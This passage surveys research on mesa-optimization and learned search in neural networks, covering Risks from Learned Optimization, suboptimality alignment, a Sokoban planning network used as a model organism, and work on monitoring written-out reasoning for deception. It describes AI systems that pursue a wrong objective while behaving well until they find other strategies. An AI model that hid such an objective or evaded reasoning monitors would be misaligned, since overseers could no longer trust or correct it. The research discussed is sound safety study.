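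$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

For example, if *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*², the best choice with 10 situations is 5 bits of internal search out of a total of 1,002.5. With 100 situations, it is 50 out of 125. So internal search is more valuable when situations are more varied, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this is why search suits chess and Go. They thought that a network trained to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search, and that building in a search might reduce the benefit of learning one. Leela's network learned to use future moves even though it normally runs inside a tree search, but what it learned may fall well short of tree search.

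A penalty on running time should have the opposite effect, because it rewards heuristics worked out during training. A fixed number of layers probably has a similar effect, which fits the compensation argument. But Hubinger and colleagues warn that if a network does learn to search, time pressure may also favour an objective that is easier to compute than the intended one.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* also describes *suboptimality alignment*, in which a system with the wrong objective behaves well because of some limit or error in its reasoning. For example, it may know only a simple strategy that happens to suit its developers, and stop behaving well once it has run long enough to find a more complicated one. The paper excludes systems that have the right objective and merely make mistakes, so a horizon effect in a chess network is not in itself a sign of a wrong objective. The paper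 presents the danger as a theoretical possibility and says that the systems existing in 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

Later writers disagree about how useful the category is. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) also define optimization by the structure of a computation, but say they are confused about how to look for it in transformers. Hudson, writing mostly in 2022, thought the models of the time did not search particularly well, and suggested looking for the heuristics that make up a search instead of a complete search. Hudson was still particularly concerned about general search, because it could find extreme policies that a model had not shown in training.

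In slides for ICLR 2026, Tucker, Gleave and Garriga-Alonso present a planning network as "a mesa-optimizer model organism", a simple case for studying mesa-optimizers. They define search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. By that definition, the evidence for search in the Sokoban network is still incomplete.

Xu and colleagues conclude that if language models can plan only a few steps internally, they have to write out longer reasoning, which people can monitor for signs of deception or harmful intent. Models that the researchers trained to write out each step solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. But the limit applies to strategies that a model must discover from final answers alone, and the mixed training that reached 15 steps avoids it. They also trained a small transformer to gradually do without the written steps, and it then solved six-step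 problems with two branches perfectly. They acknowledge that other kinds of reasoning may not have the same limit.
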